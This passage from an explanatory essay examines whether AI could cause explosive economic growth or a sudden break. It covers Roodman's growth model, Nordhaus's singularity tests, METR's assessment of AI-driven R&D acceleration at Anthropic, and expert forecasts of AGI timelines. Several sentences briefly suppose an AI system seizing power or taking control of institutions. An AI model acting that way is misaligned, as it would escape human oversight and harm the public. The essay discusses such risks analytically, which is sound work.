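The expression in brackets shrinks to zero when t = 1/(B g), and output then becomes infinite. With B = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year, that takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

This can happen because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8, the third 9.8 and the fourth 6.9, so infinitely many fit into 67 years. After 60 years, output is a hundred times its starting level and growth reaches 30% a year, a common threshold for transformative AI. Under ordinary exponential growth of 3% a year, every doubling would take 23 years.

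Like the change Kurzweil expected, the explosion in Roodman's model would be fast but not a discontinuity. Unlike Hanson's history, which has breaks between growth modes, Roodman's is continuous, so if Roodman is right, people could in principle see an explosion coming decades ahead.

Roodman shows that the equation is a special case of standard economic models once they include investment in technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which triples each input and raises output ninefold to 36. If the generation after that invests the same share of output, output will grow by a factor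 of 49.

Technology can make economic growth explosive because everybody can use the same idea at once, unlike a field, which two farmers cannot plough at the same time. The economist Robert Solow, whose models became standard in the 1950s, avoided explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate however much people invest in it.

### Did the industrial revolution break the trend?

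Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, because plagues, wars and inventions push growth off course, and simulated thousands of histories. When the simulations started in 2019, output became infinite by 2047 in half of them, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He calculated the chance that output would never explode as 1 in 10^69. Such a small probability is a reason to be wary of the model. The calculation assumes that the equation is exactly right and will stay right, and both assumptions are in doubt.

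He then checked whether the model would have predicted each part of history from what came before. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the simulations for those years took the earlier growth into account. Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century did break with the past. The smooth curve fits twelve thousand years of history well but cannot fully explain the industrial revolution, which favours Hanson's view that the pace of growth can change abruptly.

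### What the infinity can mean

No economy can produce an infinite amount. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but their curve fitted the previous two thousand years well. When the date passed, world population was a little over eight billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

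Roodman interprets an infinity as a sign that the equation stops working before that date. Some factor that was once small enough to ignore will become important. For example, the equation assumes that new inventions spread instantly, but they take time. If such delays were the only limit, output could still become enormous.

When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively, exhausted its resources and collapsed. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) concludes that the economy tends towards instability rather than steady growth. The infinity is therefore not a reliable guide to when growth will break from its trend, or in which direction. It does show that the historical pattern of growth speeding up as the economy gets bigger cannot last for ever and could end abruptly.

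### Weak data, slower growth and fewer children

Roodman's starting figure for world output, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is a guess of four million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of the least a person can live on. His next figure is for 5,000 years later. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Errors in these early figures could change the shape of the curve and make a series of separate growth modes look more or less plausible.

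Recent data are much better, and they fit the curve badly. Since about 1970 the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily than Roodman's model would predict, and all four of his data points since 1990 are below its predictions. His fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies that B is about 0.56 and that the economy was growing by more than 6% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. If the equation starts from growth of 3% in 2026, the date at which output becomes infinite moves from 2047 to about 2086.

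Even this later date may be too early. In an online discussion entitled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter pointed out that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, and so do periods of stagnation. Roodman's model doesn't account for this clustering, and the commenter thought that correcting for it would delay an explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

Falling birth rates explain why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more food allowed more children to survive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer led to extra people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to reconcile the great acceleration of world growth over ten thousand years with the roughly constant growth of output per person in the leading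 economies over the last 150.

This objection is stronger than the complaint about ancient data because it identifies which part of the mechanism failed and what would have to change. If AI systems could do research and companies could use their profits to run more of them, output would again produce more minds and more ideas. Past growth is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it can't establish that AI will be capable of it.

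### Nordhaus's tests

An economy close to such an explosion should already look unusual. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used this idea to test whether an explosion was near. He considered an economy in which computers become steadily better at replacing labour. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant and capital (machines, buildings and software) becomes 10% more effective each year.

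The result depends on how easily companies can replace labour with computing. If computers can only help workers, scarce labour will hold growth back however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus assumed that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use 1.25% more of it per worker. Because use rises faster than the price falls, the owners of capital receive a growing share of income. Economic growth then gradually speeds up without faster innovation.

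An approaching singularity should therefore bring faster growth in productivity and wages, cheaper capital goods, more capital per unit of output, and a larger share of income for capital. Computers and software should also make up more of the capital stock. Nordhaus found that productivity and wage growth had been slowing, and that capital was falling relative to output. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were rising, but would take about a century or more to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* noted that four of the model's six predictions had pointed in the wrong direction.

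Nordhaus had circulated early versions of the paper since 2015, well before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of his tests and adds nine other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation. For each measure, the researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate its path if it had stayed around its 2010 level. They count a recent value above 80% of the simulations as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

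On 1 July 2026 two of the twelve measures gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put only two or three in the mild or strong categories. But many of the measures overlap, and because they are compared with 2010, an old trend can count as evidence simply by continuing. Both strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began before 2019. Growth in output and productivity was neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

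These tests would work best if the change came gradually, as in Nordhaus's model. If a new growth mode began with a technology that companies had not yet adopted, the statistics could look normal until shortly before the change.

### Growth and productivity in late 2026

In the latest figures, American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, the economy would double in about 16 years, which is still far slower than the usual threshold for transformative AI.

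One quarter is also a poor guide to the trend. The chart accompanying *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. Annual rates magnify such swings because they assume that one quarter's growth continues for a year. The 4.3% rate means that the economy grew by about 1.1% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

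Productivity, or output per hour of work, is closer to what Nordhaus wanted to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose by 2.4%, slightly more than the first estimate in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

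| US productivity growth, businesses outside farming | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Average since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Average from late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |

American productivity is growing clearly faster than in the 2010s, an unusually slow decade, but the latest yearly growth rate is only slightly above the average since 1947. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus's model predicts a fall in this share, but it had been declining long before companies used modern AI, so the record low cannot show how much AI has contributed.

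Economists disagree about the cause of the recent improvement. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks companies are beginning to profit from years of investment in AI. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Revised figures showed that employers had added only 181,000 jobs that year, while output seemed to be growing strongly. But forecasters then expected growth of 3.7% for the last quarter of 2025, and the figure in the later data was 0.2%, which weakens the case for a boom that year.

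Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, prefer a more ordinary explanation. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner, and have since let the extra workers go. Output per hour would then rise without any new technology, but only until firms had finished adjusting. But the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for lawmakers, expects a more lasting gain, and in February 2026 it included an increase in productivity from AI in its main economic forecast for the first time.

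## Could AI speed up its own development enough to cause a sudden break?

World economic growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people. AI that can do research might restart that feedback loop. The effect would appear first at the companies that build AI, because they can use each new system to help make the next one.

### I. J. Good's argument

I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".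 He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

An intelligence explosion requires the gains from better designers to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. It therefore doesn't follow "unquestionably", as Good thought it would. If each generation of machines is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design, improvement continues forever and keeps getting slower.

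Modern versions of the argument don't require a machine as capable as Good's. AI only has to be good at AI research, and it might reach that level while it is still poor at many other things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is "not inevitable".

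### When does the feedback accelerate?

An equation from the economics of innovation makes Good's missing condition explicit. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) L^c

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = L^c ÷ A^b. The number c measures how much extra effort helps. If c is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but c is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number b measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If b is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 29% each time software quality doubles.

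While people do the research, L can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^c and divides it by 2^b, and the next doubling takes 2^−(c−b) times as long as the last. If c is greater than b, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

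Total time = length of first doubling ÷ (1 − 2^−(c−b))

This is Roodman's equation for the world economy again, with c − b in place of his B. If c equals b, growth is steady, and if c is smaller than b, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. The table compares two invented cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | b = 0.5, c = 0.8 | b = 0.8, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
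| Each doubling, compared with the last | 19% shorter | 15% longer |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times as good | 28 months | 10 years |
| Time until the equation gives infinity | 32 months | Never |

In the first case, the first five doublings take 21 months and the next five take seven. The doublings could not go on forever, since a chip limits what even perfect software can do. How dramatic the explosion would be depends on how many doublings remain before that limit.

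A sudden break is still possible even if ideas are getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. But the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so c was roughly five times b for chips. The ratio may be lower for software, and quite small errors in b or c can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

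The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would become ten times faster and then stay at that speed. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove that bottleneck.

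### Experiments need chips

Removing people from AI research would still leave computing power as a bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by training and running models, which takes computing power, and better software does not create more chips. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom named computing power as a possible limit. Some saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Five interviewees mentioned a shortage of good data.

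Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which both inputs matter:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

These weights change the first case in the table. If the stock of chips is fixed and only labour grows with A, the effective value of c falls from 0.8 to 0.44, which is below b. Each doubling then takes about 4% longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes about six years instead of 28 months. Under a stricter version of the objection, labour cannot replace computing power at all, so progress would depend on the supply of chips, however many AI researchers a company could run.

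One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment that needed 1,000 chips last year needs only 100 today, the same data centre can run ten times as many. If the chips needed for every experiment fell in proportion to the rise in A, the effective supply of computing power would grow with A, and the explosion would return. But the benefits of some improvements may appear only in very large models, so testing them would still take many chips. Another reply is that AI might choose experiments better and waste fewer chips. Algebra cannot show how large either effect is, so evidence from inside an AI company is especially valuable.

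### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most such evidence came from the companies themselves until 5 November 2026, when METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team saw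 scores for unreleased models and the date when most employees could first use each one. The team did not ask to try these models, and Anthropic did not offer.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

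The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about two years of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts would call this a jump of about one year, well short of the ten years it required for a moderate discontinuity. METR's evidence suggests a change in the rate of progress, which could matter more than a jump if it lasts.

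The interval understates the uncertainty in the result. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

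METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined figure misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate.

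METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff disagreed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's two estimates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

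People still direct the most important work. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The self-improvement loop in Good's argument is therefore not yet complete. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

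### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could describe the kinds of evidence removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure or the absence of bottlenecks, and the case for an explosion depends heavily on both.

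METR disclosed other reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also relies on AI companies for access, and acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

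There is little sign, though, that the evaluators simply found what they had expected. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

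### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Cotra notes that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. The training runs did not start growing faster, so the algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. If they had supplied 60% of earlier progress, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally to research. If only labour increases, progress rises with its square root, so labour must rise by a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which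 raises her estimate to a factor of about ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic also says its engineers now produce eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. From a similar figure, Kwa (2026) infers that AI has more than doubled researchers' effective output, but Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions. The inference would fail if the code were wordier or less useful than the code people used to write. The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a modest boost to a tenfold one.

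Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers further, so that the researchers produce still better models even sooner. Her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold boost to labour today does not show that this loop is accelerating. By Cotra's reasoning, the boost has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace, because ideas get harder to find. METR measured one change of pace, and we can't tell from that whether the next will be larger or smaller.

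Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from the assessment. Tom Davidson now thinks AI will fully automate AI research considerably sooner than he had expected. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback into three steps:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson thinks the recent evidence for this is much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate improvement in the models produced a large increase in labour.
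- **More labour increases total research effort.** Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which in his view rules out the strictest version of the chip objection. He still thinks chips could become a serious limit later.
- **More effort produces better AI.** This link looks slightly stronger than before, because some recent progress came from techniques that made improvement easier, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

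Davidson thinks the outcome "still could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two or three times faster.

Tadepalli's argument challenges Davidson's second step. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use chips for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that, if it did, AI was responsible for less than half of the acceleration. Greenblatt's weights show roughly why. If labour and research computing power grew together, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

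The doubling would then be much weaker evidence of what happens when chips are scarce, because they might not have been scarce. Cotra's tenfold estimate would fall as well, since labour would not have had to produce the whole doubling. Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than its accounts would be. Still, the objection shows that the most important measurement is the growth of computing power used for research. If Tadepalli is right, governments could slow the feedback by limiting that computing power.

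### Choosing the right experiments

When chips are scarce, which experiments researchers run matters more than how quickly they can program them. In 15 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which even experts with decades of experience find hard. A doctoral student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce ideas that changed the field.

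Researchers call this skill "taste", and a fair test would have to exclude programming skill. An AI and a group of human experts could each design experiments for the same open-ended research tasks, and the same coding agent could run the experiments for both. If the AI reached equally good conclusions with half the computing power, that would suggest it had better taste.

If that advantage carried over to all of a company's research, its existing chips would do the work of twice as many. With Greenblatt's weights, that would speed up software progress by about 37%. A clear win would also undermine the claim that AI can only do the routine parts of research. But it would not show that the AI could choose worthwhile research questions, because people would have chosen the tasks.

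Chips could remain scarce even if better algorithms made larger training runs unnecessary. If finding the best algorithms takes many experiments, a company might need far more chips for those experiments than for training the final model.

### Would faster research change society suddenly?

An explosion in AI research could begin without most people noticing. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people they called experts, who had experience in AI forecasting or research. They asked separately about faster AI progress and about its effects on the world.

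The first event was a threefold acceleration, meaning that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The organisers measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a company uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

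The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Success at day-long tasks would have changed few forecasts, because many participants already expected it by 2027. METR later found a doubling at Anthropic, which is less than the threefold acceleration, and measured it with benchmarks.

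The experts and superforecasters did not move closer to agreement about the consequences. The survey included four extreme events, among them a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within one year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained wide even when the organisers told them to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold.

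The written explanations show why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, but thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such rapid changes anyway. Eighteen people are too few for precise estimates, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. But the survey suggests that people who agreed about how much AI research would speed up would still disagree about the effects on society.

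Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People in the companies see new systems first, but companies also attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that colleagues who raised the subject risked looking like cranks. Sixteen of the 25 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject.

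Secrecy could make steady progress look sudden. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy argued that a company might earn more by using scarce chips for its own research than by selling access to them, and would avoid helping its rivals. Others replied that AI companies need revenue to attract investors, so they can't hold back their best products. If companies do keep such AI for themselves, it could surprise the public as much as American steamships surprised Japan in 1853.

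### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. After AI methods improve, they say, companies must still build useful products and people must learn to work with them. METR's figures, even if correct, would therefore not refute their argument.

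The strongest case against a sudden break starts from the time it takes for a new capability to change how people live. Before a hospital can safely replace its procedures with a better model, it has to test the model on its own patients, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If doctors want to know whether a drug keeps people alive for five years, they must wait five years, however quickly AI designed it. A thousandfold improvement in software would remove few of these delays.

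Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful AI is outside the laboratory. METR's assessment covers mainly tasks whose results are easy to check, but managers, judges and diplomats often make decisions that nobody can evaluate for months or years. Economic data also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, since American productivity grew at close to its long-run average while Anthropic's models may have been improving at twice their old pace.

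This is a good reason to doubt that a sudden break in AI research would quickly lead to a sudden break in economic growth. It is a weaker reason to doubt other kinds of sudden change, because institutions delay only those who need their cooperation. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without its customers' approval. Criminals attacking a power grid, or an AI system trying to seize power, would not need institutions to cooperate either. Slow adoption can also make later change more sudden. If companies use only a small part of what AI can do, competition or a crisis could push many of them to adopt the rest at once.

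Remedies also depend on institutions. Seventeen of the interviewed researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same reason when he called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If AI research stayed twice as fast, an international inspection system that took three years to set up would have to cope with six years of progress at the old rate. Slow institutions might therefore protect society from an abrupt economic transformation but still miss the last chance to prevent a disaster.

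Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow adoption, but they also argue for resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Some of this preparation doesn't require predicting which system will be dangerous or when it will appear. A hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI planned it. Resilience works for harms people can recover from, but backups would be little help if AI systems had already taken control of the institutions meant to use them.

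## When do experts, models, markets and the public expect transformative AI?

In 2026, forecasters gave median dates between about 2027 and 2050 for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. The large surveys all predate that autumn, when AI solved several famous mathematical problems and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The forecasts published since then come from a few people who follow AI closely, most of whom expect this kind of AI within a few years.

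### AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast for this "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

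Some of the survey's answers contradict each other. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. But the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. A machine that did every task better than people could do that job too, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The survey is good evidence that many researchers already took AGI seriously as a near-term possibility in 2023, but its exact dates deserve little weight.

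### An expert panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel, LEAP, that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that little research had mapped the full range of opinion among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. LEAP includes these groups as well as superforecasters.

Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

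- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

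The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%). It doesn't pass 50% until about 2057, if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, because combining two medians is not the same as combining each person's answers.

The panel also forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9, and the rise of humans is at Level 10.

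| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

Levels 9 and 10 are the closest match to transformative AI, and the experts gave them a combined chance of 35%. Yet their answers about AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull upwards, while the AGI figures are medians. AI could also change the world without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, since a system that beat top professionals in every occupation except one would not qualify.

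Some panellists had also answered this question about impact in summer 2025. Among them, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their answer by less than one level.

AI had nearly reached the level in one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel's ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy instead, so the spring dates for AGI are probably still the panel's latest.

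### People who work on AI and its risks

Leaders in AI safety expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private meeting on threats to humanity's survival estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The definition includes physical jobs, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer. The group probably leans towards early dates, because the organisers invited people who worry about such threats, and people who think AGI is a century away are unlikely to make a career in AI safety.

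The heads of AI companies have given the earliest dates of any group. In January 2025 they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had been too cautious.

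Most of the national security specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* also expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. But 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, so they may not be typical of their profession.

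### Forecasting platforms

In August 2020, Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting website Metaculus, asking users to predict when a system that could pass four tests would arrive. One test requires general robotic skill, such as assembling a complicated model car from written instructions. About 1,800 people have made forecasts, and they can revise them at any time.

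The median date forecast on Metaculus was about 50 years away in 2020. By October 2025 it was 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045, and it was still 2033 in February 2026. By late July 2026 it was 8 November 2030. The question had not changed, so the forecasters must have changed their minds or different people must have joined.

Metaculus also has an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, which does not require a robot. Its median date hardly moved between the October 2025 and July 2026 forecasts, going from August to September 2027. The expected gap between the two milestones therefore shrank from about six years to three, so the first would give less warning of the second.

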